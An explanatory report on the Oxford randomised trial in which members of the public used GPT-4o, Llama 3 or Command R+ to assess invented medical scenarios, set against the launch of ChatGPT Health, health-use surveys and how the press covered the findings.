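# The Oxford study of chatbot medical advice: how it was received as ChatGPT Health launched

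## What the Oxford study tested and found

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes answers to what a user types. Companies build chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, on LLMs. Health is now one of the subjects people ask chatbots about most, and the Oxford study is a randomised trial of whether asking helps them. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne, Adam Mahdi and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, ran the experiment in late 2024. In 2025 they posted a preprint, a paper put online before a journal has reviewed and published it. Nature Medicine published the final version on 9 February 2026, a month after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health questions inside ChatGPT.

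The researchers gave members of the public an invented medical problem and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do. People who used a chatbot were worse at identifying the problem than people who used their ordinary sources, and no better at deciding what to do. Yet the models named a correct condition almost every time when the researchers gave them the same problems directly. This account is based on Oxford's statements and published reports, including later papers that use the study's data.

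The participants were doing a lay version of triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it. Doctors call it under-triage when the advice is less urgent than the case needs, and over-triage when it is more urgent. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, health authorities around the world are looking at chatbots as a first point of contact for patients, and a strategy paper from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) uses the phrase "new gateway to the healthcare system".

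Much of the optimism came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, used to compare models. LLMs score close to full marks on questions from medical licensing exams. Mahdi, the study's senior author, suspected that tidy exam questions poorly predicted how well the models would serve real patients. "Medicine is messy, is incomplete," he said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

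### The experiment

Doctors working with the team wrote ten vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed into the space around the brain, and included pneumonia, anaemia and gallstones. VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, an article on the preprint, describes one vignette, in which a 20-year-old engineering student develops a crippling headache on a night out. It hurts him to look down, which is an important clue. He also drinks regularly, shares a flat with six friends and has just finished stressful exams, details the doctors included as distractions. For each vignette, the doctors agreed unanimously on which conditions would count as correct and on the right course of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The student has a subarachnoid haemorrhage and should go to hospital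 at once.

The team then recruited 1,298 people online, selecting them to represent the demographics of the UK adult population, according to the study's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026). Most had no medical training. The team randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups had a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The researchers picked GPT-4o for its popularity, Llama 3 because anyone can download it, and Command R+ because it can search the web while composing an answer.

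The fourth group, the control, used whatever source they would normally use at home. For most of them that meant Google or another search engine, though The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* also lists people's own experience and the NHS website. The trial therefore mainly compared chatbots with web search. No group saw a doctor or had to manage without any source of help. People who like chatbots may differ from people who don't in age, education or confidence, and random assignment spreads those differences across all four groups.

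Participants had to make decisions about the scenario "as though they had encountered it at home", in the words of the study, quoted in 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. Those with a chatbot had to send it at least one message and could send as many more as they liked. Everyone then said what condition might explain the symptoms and where they should seek help. They chose where to seek help on a five-step scale that ran from staying at home to calling an ambulance, according to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*

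Published accounts disagree about how many scenarios each person saw. EMJ and heise online report one of the ten, while Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which carries the publisher's press release, reports all ten. The transcripts suggest a number in between. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, counts 1,800 conversations in the study's public dataset. If the four groups were about equal in size, some 970 people had a chatbot, which makes a little under two conversations each. The study's percentages are therefore best read as shares of attempts at a scenario, with some people making more than one.

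The team also ran the scenarios without human participants. In one version, the researchers entered the full text of each vignette directly into the models. In another, a second LLM played the patient, with instructions to put the vignette into lay language, keep its messages short, use no medical knowledge and not make up symptoms.

How far these results apply to people at home with real pain is debatable. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford University network that evaluates medical AI, told the New York Times that people may ask about made-up scenarios differently from how they would ask about their own health. Real symptoms could make their questions better or worse. Someone with a stomach ache knows where it hurts without checking a text, but Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist, told VentureBeat that a person in blinding pain would not write good prompts either. *Towards Better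 Health Conversations* (2025), a later paper on how people talk to health chatbots, raised the same doubt and reported finding no earlier study of laypeople using working chatbots on their own health problems. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* also noted that participants reached the models through a programming interface instead of the finished ChatGPT product, and without the standing instructions that companies normally add to shape a chatbot's behaviour.

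### The results side by side

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, give 94.9% and 56.3% for the models alone, and less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% for people using them. The control group's figures, as heise online reports them, were 47% on the condition and around 43% on the course of action. Suppose 100 people each work through one scenario. The number who get each answer right would be roughly this:

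| Who answers | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full vignette | 95 | 56 |
| People using a chatbot | 34 at most | 44 at most |
| Control group | 47 | about 43 |

The middle row gives upper limits because it covers three chatbot groups, the best of which identified the condition in 34.5% of cases.

Chatbot users were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition, by at least 12 people in every 100, and did equally well at choosing what to do. Oxford's statements cover both outcomes by saying that chatbots were "no better" than traditional methods, which is accurate but omits that chatbot users did worse at naming the condition. Mahdi was more explicit in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, which put the control group at more than 40% and chatbot users at an average of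 35%, a gap he called statistically meaningful. Payne, a GP and the study's lead medical practitioner, wrote in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that chatbot users were less likely to identify the correct condition and no better at working out where to seek care.

VentureBeat overstated the gap when it wrote that the control group was "76% more likely" to identify the right conditions. Going from 34.5% to 47% is an increase of about 36%. The larger figure looks like it came from a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), which is always further from one than the plain ratio of the percentages.

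The widest gap in the table is between the first two rows, but Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, questioned that comparison. She told heise online that it was "somewhat misleading" to say the models did much better alone, because people with expertise and experience of LLMs had probably written the queries. Her objection is reasonable, since a complete vignette in a doctor's wording is easier to answer than a stranger's two-line message. The figure of 95 in 100 is therefore best taken as a measure of what the models can do when somebody has already gathered the facts.

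The researchers also ran the test with an LLM playing the patient. These simulated patients worked from the same vignettes, wrote short messages in lay terms, and identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so plain language and short messages may account for part of the fall from 95%. Real people did much worse than the simulated patients, which is why the researchers reject simulations as a substitute for human participants in safety testing. Scores on medical exam questions were no better at predicting how real people would do. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on MedQA, a benchmark of such questions, than participants did when using them. In some of those comparisons, the model scored above 80% and participants scored below 20%.

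### Where the conversations went wrong

The researchers kept the transcripts, so they could look for the point at which the right answer got lost. The chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of conversations, heise online reports, but at most 34.5% of participants' final answers contained one. In about 30 of every 100 conversations, then, the chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition, and in at least another 30 it did but the participant answered something else. Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, an article for the British Medical Association's magazine, describes how the right diagnosis came up at some point, but by the end of the chat the person no longer considered it a real possibility.

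Part of the reason is that the chatbots rarely suggested the right condition without also suggesting wrong ones. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. The Decoder reports that participants included about 1.33 of these in their answers, and that only around a third of those were correct. Mahdi told the BBC, in remarks that GMX carried, that when a chatbot listed three possible conditions, "people were left to guess which of those can fit".

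A conversation reprinted by Amelung and colleagues shows what that guessing involved. The participant was playing a 26-year-old new mother who felt exhausted and short of breath. The chatbot first declined to give medical advice, then told her that these were common symptoms of angina or a heart attack. When she added that she had nearly fainted and looked pale, it suggested dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar. It did not say which was most likely or mention her heart again. Anaemia, third in that list, was one of the conditions in the study's set. The chat was one of the longest in the dataset, so it is not typical, but it shows the chatbot giving sound and unsound suggestions in the same tone.

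In other conversations, the participant left out important details. One person with the gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, could bring on vomiting and seemed to coincide with a takeaway, but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. (Press accounts also list severity as missing, but the message does call the pains severe.) Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. Fatty food can also set off gallstone pain, so the takeaway fits either explanation. The location of the pain would have helped to tell them apart.

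The New York Times attributed about half of the mistakes to users. The researchers read only about 30 of the conversations closely by hand, so if the estimate comes from that reading, it rests on a small sample. It also depends on what one expects of a patient. Bean, the lead author, said that users should not necessarily have to frame the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

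Doctors do ask questions, because patients don't know which facts will decide the diagnosis. Asking them is a large part of diagnosing. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history alone matched their final diagnosis.

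The chatbots in the Oxford study seldom did this work. Amelung and colleagues had two experts rate twelve of the longest conversations using a scheme that medical schools use to assess applicants' manner with patients. The experts rated the chatbots as polite and found that they mostly left people free to make up their own minds. The chatbots did worst on structuring, which covers asking targeted questions at the right moment and fitting the answers together. In a rare exception, a chatbot responded to a complaint of tummy pain by asking about food and stress. It then attributed the pain to overeating and returned an empty reply to the next message, and the participant had to be the one to ask whether to see a GP. Twelve conversations are too few to establish how common any of this was, and the raters had no doctors' conversations for comparison.

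### Two headaches

News reports most often cited two conversations from the haemorrhage scenario. Both participants had the same vignette and used GPT-4o. One typed that they had a "terrible headache", that their neck was too stiff to look down and that light hurt their eyes. GPT-4o replied that this might be a migraine or a tension headache. It recommended resting in a dark, quiet room, taking over-the-counter pain relief and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

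The other participant wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever". They repeated that the pain had come on suddenly, mentioned trouble concentrating, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o advised them to seek immediate medical attention by going to the emergency room or calling an ambulance, since the symptoms could indicate meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

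The "terrible headache" reply is a clear case of under-triage, and Science News remarked that the advice might kill the patient. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the New York Times. Those words matter to a doctor, because a sudden headache that is the worst of a person's life is the textbook sign of this kind of bleed. The participant who got the bad advice had not said that the headache was sudden or the worst they had ever had. But they had reported a stiff neck and pain from light, which together are also a warning sign, and GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began. Some press accounts say that the two people described the same symptoms, which makes GPT-4o's replies seem more arbitrary than they do when read with the full messages.

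The two messages also don't show which word changed the answer, because they differ in several places, including the direct request for a course of action, and an LLM can give different replies to identical wording. Mahdi told Science News that it isn't known why such changes have so large an effect. The authors found the same sensitivity elsewhere. In their summary on the Oxford site, Bean and Payne give the example of answers that shifted when a participant mentioned having returned from Saudi Arabia.

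### Knowing the condition and judging the urgency

Better conversations with the chatbots would have helped participants less in choosing a course of action than in identifying the condition. Given the whole vignette, the models chose the right course of action 56% of the time. A participant who drew out and followed that advice perfectly would have matched that, compared with 43% for someone using Google. The room for improvement in identifying the condition was far larger, from 47% to 95%.

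The preprint's results for each model, as listed by The Decoder, suggest that a model that is better at naming a relevant condition is not necessarily better at choosing what to do. Llama 3 was the best at naming a condition, at 99.2%, and the worst at choosing what to do, at 48.8%. GPT-4o scored 94.7% on conditions and 64.7% on what to do, and Command R+ scored 90.8% and 55.5%.

Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients interact with AI at the Mass General Brigham hospital group in Boston, gave the New York Times a likely explanation. She said the models learn mainly from medical textbooks and case reports, and get far less exposure to the free-form decisions doctors learn to make through experience. A case report contains many clues to the patient's condition, but a model can learn less from it about whether someone with only half of those clues should wait to see a doctor. The study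 didn't test her explanation, but it fits the pattern in the scores.

Some participants asked the chatbot directly how urgent their case was. In another of the long chats that Amelung and colleagues reprint, the chatbot first told a person with months of abdominal pain that the symptoms were "likely to be short-lived". After the person mentioned vomiting twice in the past week, the chatbot called this a cause for concern and advised seeing a healthcare provider. The participant asked whether they needed to be seen that day, and the chatbot replied that it could find no relevant information. The participant asked again in nearly the same words and got nearly the same reply.

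## Health questions to chatbots and the launch of ChatGPT Health in January 2026

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. It has since raised that figure to 300 million. These people ask for their own reasons, while participants in the Oxford study asked about illnesses they didn't have. The study would matter to a great many people if its results applied to even a small part of this use, but it is hard to tell from OpenAI's figures how small that part is.

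### What OpenAI counted

The number comes from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), which attributes it to a "de-identified analysis of conversations", meaning an analysis of chats with the details that identify users removed. OpenAI did not explain there how it sorted the conversations or what it counted as "health and wellness", and nobody outside the company can repeat the count.

The figure counts people who asked at least one health question in a week, so someone who wanted a high-protein lunch counts the same as someone who spent the night describing chest pain. The announcement's examples of health use include planning workouts and comparing insurance plans. Some people ask on behalf of others. In another OpenAI publication, a tax professional in San Francisco tells ChatGPT about the sudden vision loss of her mother, who is in Indonesia.

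OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published the same week, gives a slightly different total. It reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or just over 200 million people, sent a message about "healthcare" each week. OpenAI did not explain why the launch announcement's total is 30 million higher, but the difference may come from adding "wellness", from growth or from a different method.

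Some coverage reported the 230 million people who ask health questions each week as 230 million queries. The headline of DesignRush's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Health as Weekly Wellness Queries Hit 230M* makes this mistake, although the article itself has it right. The number of queries must be far higher, because OpenAI reports "billions" of ChatGPT messages about healthcare a week. Even two billion would be about nine messages per person.

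The other number in circulation, 40 million a day, also comes from *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, where OpenAI wrote that more than 40 million users worldwide turn to ChatGPT with healthcare questions every day. This too is a count of people, not of questions. Some outlets took the 40 million to be Americans, probably because the report is subtitled "How Americans are navigating the system with ChatGPT" and most of its examples are American. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), the first article on the report, made that mistake, and Axios later corrected the headline and text. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* makes the same mistake in its headline and opening sentence.

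If 40 million Americans asked chatbots health questions every day, they would make up about 15% of the country's adults. In a Pew Research Center poll that Healthcare Dive reported in April 2026, only 7% of respondents said they used chatbots for health information often or extremely often.

According to OpenAI, 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each day, and 200 million do so each week. Forty million a day adds up to 280 million over a week, so each weekly user asks on roughly 1.4 days on average. Most of them probably ask on only one day a week.

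### How much of it is about symptoms

OpenAI has not said how many of the 230 million ask the kind of question the Oxford participants faced, about what is causing symptoms and what to do. The best available hint is an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites its finding that nearly one in five involved someone assessing their own symptoms or discussing a condition. Multiplying 230 million by a fifth would be unreliable, because the analysis counted conversations rather than people and Copilot's users may differ from ChatGPT's.

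Questions to Copilot about personal symptoms rose in the evening and at night. OpenAI similarly reports that seven in ten ChatGPT health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. But that is only nine hours of the day, so if conversations were spread evenly around the clock, more than six in ten would fall outside clinic hours. Because people sleep for part of that time, the figure is still some evidence that patients turn to ChatGPT when they can't reach a clinic, but it is weaker than it first appears.

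Chat logs also cover only the conversation, so OpenAI can see that someone asked about a headache, but usually not whether they then went to hospital, or whether they would have gone without asking the chatbot.

### What independent surveys add

In its own survey, OpenAI reported that three in five US adults had used AI tools for their health or healthcare in the past three months. Independent pollsters found roughly half that share. Axios describes OpenAI's survey as one of ChatGPT users, which would explain the difference.

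The main independent surveys in the United States come from three organisations. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report one that Gallup ran with the non-profit West Health. KFF, a health policy research group, published KFF's March 2026 poll and then KFF's June 2026 poll. The Pew survey is in Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. For Britain there are Healthwatch England's *AI and algorithms in healthcare* (2025), by the country's patient watchdog, King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), and polls by Ipsos and YouGov. Their questions differ enough that nobody should read the results as a trend:

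| Survey | Sample and date of fieldwork | What people said they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthwatch England | 3,575 men in England, June 2025 | Turned to AI for health information | 1 in 10 |
| Raynes and Maese | Over 5,500 US adults, October to December 2025 | Used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| Ipsos | 1,058 British adults aged 18 to 75, online, 7 to 8 January 2026 | Used an AI chatbot for their health | 3 in 10 |
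| KFF, March | 1,343 US adults, February to March 2026 | Used AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year | 32% |
| King's College London | 2,093 UK adults, March 2026 | Used a chatbot for health advice as well as the NHS | 25% |
| | | Used a chatbot for health advice instead of the NHS | 15% |
| KFF, June | 2,480 US adults, May 2026 | Use AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
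| Kikuchi and colleagues | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
| YouGov | 2,100 UK adults, July 2026 | Turn to AI first for health information | 8% |

Gallup's 25% probably refers to a single month. Raynes and Maese give no time limit, but West Health (2026) prints the question with the opening "In the past 30 days", and the Associated Press (2026) reported the result for that period. Another figure often appears beside these, 24% of UK patients, but it doesn't belong in the table because it covers social media as well as AI and comes from Semble, a company that sells a private healthcare platform, according to Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media* (2025).

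None of these polls can confirm a worldwide weekly total. Most ask about AI tools in general, but *The tortoise and the hare of care*, from the digital health investor Rock Health, found that 23% of its US respondents had used ChatGPT itself for health information by December 2025. Still, Pew's results make it believable that a quarter of ChatGPT users ask about healthcare in a given week, as OpenAI claims. According to its questionnaire, Pew asked the health questions only of the 51% of adults who use chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). If 34% of all adults use chatbots for health, that is two thirds of chatbot users. In KFF's polls, the share of US adults who used AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024, a few months before the Oxford experiment, to 29% in May 2026.

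The American polls asked about the uses closest to the two tasks in the Oxford study. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 25% of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF's March figures were 27% for looking up symptoms or general information about conditions and 16% for deciding whether to seek care. Roughly one American adult in six has therefore used a chatbot to help decide whether to seek care, a task on which Oxford participants using chatbots did no better than people with a search engine.

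More people still use search engines than chatbots for health information. In KFF's March poll, 68% had used a search engine for this in the past year, and YouGov found that 26% of UK adults turn to one first. This makes the Oxford control group a sensible comparison, though search and AI are becoming harder to separate. Among the recent AI users in Gallup's survey, 55% had used AI built into web search, such as Google's summaries. A control group recruited today would probably read some AI-written answers without asking for them.

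### What people did with the advice

In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. In the King's College London survey, 76% of the British users said a chatbot had at some point encouraged them to seek professional advice.

In Gallup's poll, 14% of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. In the British survey, 21% of those who had used AI for health said they had at some time decided against seeking professional advice because of something a chatbot said. King's College London points out that some of these people will not have needed a doctor, but the pollsters could not check which ones.

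Many people also have worse alternatives than the Oxford control group had. A quarter of the British users said they had turned to AI because NHS waits were too long. In KFF's March poll, 19% of users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026), a review of patient feedback from 2025, quotes someone whose earliest appointment was 12 days away and who "went to ChatGPT for advice". The relevant comparison for that person is between using the chatbot and waiting 12 days, and the Oxford study had no group in that position.

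Most of the patients who wrote to Healthwatch England about AI advice were pleased with it. One had asked ChatGPT about a painful rash, and it suggested shingles, mild cases of which can clear up without treatment. The patient actually had Lyme disease, which needs treating quickly, but got treatment the same day and came to no harm. An AI tool advised a nurse who was ill to have a blood test, though she was sure she could look after herself at home. It hadn't asked the questions she expected.

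OpenAI's example of the woman in San Francisco ended better. ChatGPT warned that her mother's loss of vision, which the family had put down to tiredness, could mean dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. Her mother checked her blood pressure, went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. OpenAI chose that story to make its case, and Healthwatch England hears from people who choose to write in, so neither source shows how often each outcome happens.

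### ChatGPT Health as announced

The Oxford study did not test ChatGPT Health. The experiment took place more than a year before OpenAI announced the product, and the participants had no medical records to connect. A different team later tested ChatGPT Health on emergencies.

On 7 January, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate area inside ChatGPT that users open from the sidebar. Users who start a health conversation elsewhere in ChatGPT get a suggestion to move there. Health keeps its own files, chats and memories (details ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations). ChatGPT may use an ordinary chat, such as one about moving house, to answer a health question, but it can't use anything from Health in an ordinary chat.

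The main new feature was that users could connect their personal data. Users in the United States could link their medical records through b.well, a company that gathers patient data from healthcare providers. People could also connect Apple Health, which holds readings such as heart rate and sleep, and apps including MyFitnessPal, Weight Watchers and Peloton. They could then ask how their cholesterol was changing, or have ChatGPT summarise blood tests before an appointment.

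At a press preview, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, gave an example of what such a connection might do (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*). She said that when she was in hospital with an infection, a junior doctor prescribed a standard antibiotic. Simo checked it against her medical history in ChatGPT, which flagged that the drug could reactivate a serious infection she had had years before. The doctor said she had only a few minutes per patient and that such things were hard to spot in the records.

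Medical records would help with part of the problem the Oxford researchers found, because people forget or leave out parts of their history and the medicines they take. But the records of a healthy 20-year-old would not show that his headache came on suddenly an hour ago. He would still have to mention it, or the chatbot would have to ask. According to Axios, OpenAI said that its GPT-5 models were more likely than earlier ones to ask follow-up questions.

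OpenAI promised extra encryption for Health and said it would not use conversations there to train its foundation models, the general models that its products run on. It also said users could disconnect an app or delete Health's memories at any time. Goldman notes that HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of patient records, does not cover consumer health apps. In KFF's March poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, yet 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes.

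### The doctors and HealthBench

OpenAI said it had worked for two years with more than 260 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It said they had commented on its models' answers over 600,000 times, including on how urgently to send someone to a clinician.

With their help, the company also built HealthBench, which it uses to evaluate the model behind ChatGPT Health. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Health to answer users' medical questions* (2026), HealthBench was released in May 2025 and has more than 48,000 grading criteria, all written by physicians. It grades written answers on things like safety, clarity and whether they send the person to the right level of care, whereas an exam benchmark such as MedQA has one correct option per question.

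This is closer to what a patient needs than an exam score, and it gives credit for judging urgency well, where the models in the Oxford study were weak. But grading answers doesn't show what people do after reading them. In some of the Oxford conversations, the chatbot named a relevant condition and the participant settled on something else, which a score for the chatbot's answer would miss. Hua, Na and Ayubcha raise the further problem of timing, arguing that a model can meet the criteria for a good response while "asking, reassuring, referring, or urgently escalating at the wrong time".

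### Supporting, not replacing

OpenAI said ChatGPT Health was for "supporting, not replacing, care from clinicians" and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It mostly suggested uses where a doctor is already involved, such as understanding a test result or preparing questions for an appointment. The Oxford study provides little evidence about those uses, since its participants had no doctor and no test results.

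People use chatbots for more than their stated purpose, and OpenAI knew it. In *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, it wrote that Americans consult AI when they first feel unwell, and it presented ChatGPT as a help to people who live far from a hospital. It also asked the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, to clarify the rules for consumer AI devices, arguing that testing such a product on every possible disease was neither feasible nor necessary. Someone who asks a chatbot at night whether a pain can wait until morning is using it for triage. In the UK, 15% of adults said they had used a chatbot instead of contacting the NHS.

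OpenAI at first opened a waitlist for ChatGPT Health and let in a small group of early users, promising access for everyone on the web and on Apple's mobile devices "in the coming weeks". It excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and gave no reason in the announcement. OpenAI did not release it more widely until 23 July, when it began offering a redesigned version to adults in the United States.

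## How the press reported the study, from the 2025 preprint to February 2026

Journalists first covered the Oxford study in May 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. The preprint described the same 1,298 participants and three models, and it already contained the percentages that newspapers reported as new in February 2026.

### The first round of coverage

TechCrunch's *People struggle to get useful health advice from chatbots, study finds* (5 May 2025) reported that the chatbots had made participants less likely to identify a relevant condition and more likely to underestimate how serious their condition was. Mahdi advised people to rely on "trusted sources of information for health care decisions".

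VentureBeat and The Decoder, which wrote for readers who build or buy software, both reported that the control group identified the condition 47% of the time. VentureBeat warned companies planning a customer-service chatbot that it may do well on prewritten questions but fail with customers who are vague or annoyed. The Decoder was more careful about the study's limits than most later reports. For instance, it noted that the researchers had not tested reasoning models, LLMs that work through a problem in steps before answering.

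In July, shortly after the British government published a ten-year plan for the NHS that relied heavily on apps and AI, Johnston (2025) contrasted the plan with the study in *AI 'doctor bots' could miss serious illnesses, major study warns*, a report for the broadcaster GB News. Robert Dingwall, a social scientist at Nottingham Trent University, told her that the health department should not "bet the farm on fools' gold". Carl Heneghan, a GP who directs Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, said that untested AI can "as this study shows, harm patients seeking a diagnosis". The study could not show harm to patients, because its participants were acting out written scenarios. Johnston gave the scores of people using chatbots but not those of the control group, so her readers could not tell whether people would have done better with Google. A government spokesman replied by praising AI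 that takes notes for clinicians, which is a different use of the technology.

Blackburn, writing for the British Medical Association's magazine four days later, did include the comparison. His article opened by warning that AI chatbots "cannot replace a doctor", which he attributed to doctors and experts involved in the study. Payne told him, more mildly, that "AI can have a role in healthcare, but not as a physician." She compared the models' exam results to passing a driving theory test, which doesn't make anyone a safe driver.

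### What was new in February 2026

The paper appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026 under a new title, but the university's news page announced it under the preprint's title, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Some of the quotations were also old, including Bean's remark in the press release about "designing robust testing", which had appeared in Blackburn's article seven months earlier.

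Payne's warning to patients got the most attention. In Bean and colleagues' press release of 9 February, she said that despite the hype, "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician", and that "asking a large language model about their symptoms can be dangerous", because it can give wrong diagnoses and fail to recognise an emergency. People sometimes paraphrase the first remark as AI being "not ready to replace a doctor". The closest wording to that in the February coverage is a photo caption from the Australian news agency AAP, "AI isn't ready to replace GPs". Payne was giving her professional judgement as a GP. The trial could not measure how far chatbots fall short of a doctor, because it included no doctors.

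Reporters had two press releases to work from. Oxford's was headed "New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice", with a line underneath describing chatbots as "less helpful than search engines". It gave no percentages for the results. The release from the publisher, Springer Nature, was more cautious. It appears as Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) and on Scimex. It gave the percentages for people using chatbots but described their results only as "no better than the control group". Neither release included the control group's 47%, and most later reports also omitted it.

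Dudley-Nicholson's AAP report, *Not a real doctor*, noted that the study came a month after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. It also said that ChatGPT handled more than 230 million health questions "every day", but OpenAI had given that number as people per week. Science News similarly misreported 40 million daily users as 40 million daily questions. AFP, Reuters and the BBC did not mention ChatGPT Health, and many readers therefore saw the study presented as a story about chatbots in general.

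### How the main reports differed

Reuters ran the plainest headline, *AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice* (2026). Its article kept close to the publisher's release and described the control group correctly. Mahdi told Reuters there was a "huge gap" between what AI could do and what happened when people used it. He and his colleagues planned a similar study in other countries and languages.

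AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) had a harsher headline than its text justified. The article's main claim was only that chatbots did not give people better advice than they could find by traditional methods. AFP sought outside comment from David Shaw, a bioethicist at Maastricht University, who called the study "very important" because it highlighted "real medical risks". AFP also repeated a figure that TechCrunch had used the previous May, that one in six American adults ask chatbots about health at least monthly. That figure matches a KFF poll from June 2024, 20 months earlier.

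The BBC made the most serious mistake. In *Using AI for medical advice 'dangerous', study finds*, Gudge wrote that some participants had used "more traditional methods - such as seeing a GP", but none of them saw a GP. The confusion may have started with Oxford's release, which mentions seeing a GP as one of the decisions participants could make at the end. Readers of the BBC's story would reasonably think that the researchers had compared chatbots with doctors. Gudge also did not report how the two groups' results compared.

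Longer reports appeared in the New York Times, Science News and heise online, a German technology site. In the Times story, *Health Advice From A.I. Chatbots Is Frequently Wrong, Study Shows*, Rosenbluth (2026) noted the study's weak points, including that the scenarios were made up and that companies had since replaced the models. She also included OpenAI's reply on the second point. Science News interviewed Scott Lucas of ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, and Michelle Li, who researches medical AI at Harvard. Neither disputed the findings, and Li said they confirmed worries that machine learning researchers had long discussed.

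heise online had three outside experts, and one of them, Ute Schmid, was the only person in these reports to criticise how the researchers presented their results. Kerstin Denecke of the Bern University of Applied Sciences set out what a medical chatbot ought to do instead. It should recognise emergencies reliably and take a structured history, she said, and it should "not be tempted to make a diagnosis".

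The six reports compare as follows:

| Report | Description in the headline | Control group's results | Outside experts | Limits mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | "No better than other methods" | "No better", without figures | None | None |
| AFP | "Bad health advice" | "No better", without figures | Shaw | None |
| Gudge, BBC | "Dangerous" | Not given | None | None |
| Rosenbluth, New York Times | "Frequently wrong" | "No better", without figures | Goh, Bitterman | Invented scenarios, older models |
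| Science News | "Stump AI chatbots" | More than 40% on the condition | Lucas, Li | Models from late 2024 |
| heise online | "Sobering results" | 47% on the condition, about 43% on what to do | Reinhardt, Schmid, Denecke | Older models, Schmid's objection |

Only Science News and heise online gave a number for the control group. People who had read VentureBeat or The Decoder in 2025 knew more about that group than most people who read about the published paper.

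404 Media described the control group correctly in an article headlined "Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds". Bean and colleagues used nearly the same phrase when they introduced the paper on their laboratory's website, writing that "chatbots still make terrible doctors".

### One story under many headlines

Much of the worldwide coverage repeated the same few articles. News agencies sell their reports to other outlets, which can change the headline and sometimes the text. AFP's story ran in Kenya, and Gulf Today in the United Arab Emirates published it as *Artificial intelligence chatbots give bad health advice, reveals new research* (2026), while eNCA in South Africa used *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*. The Reuters report ran in Pakistan, in India as Deccan Herald's *AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice* (2026), and in Vietnam,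 where Tuoi Tre News also kept the agency's headline. Citi Newsroom in Ghana republished the BBC's story, including the word "dangerous".

Readers got different accounts of the study depending partly on which agency their newspaper used. In Malaysia, Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) came from AFP. The Star published the Reuters version on 10 February and later ran the New York Times article, so its readers saw the experiment described first as "no better than other methods" and then as "frequently wrong". The San Juan Daily Star in Puerto Rico reprinted the Times article on 10 March, a month after the original.

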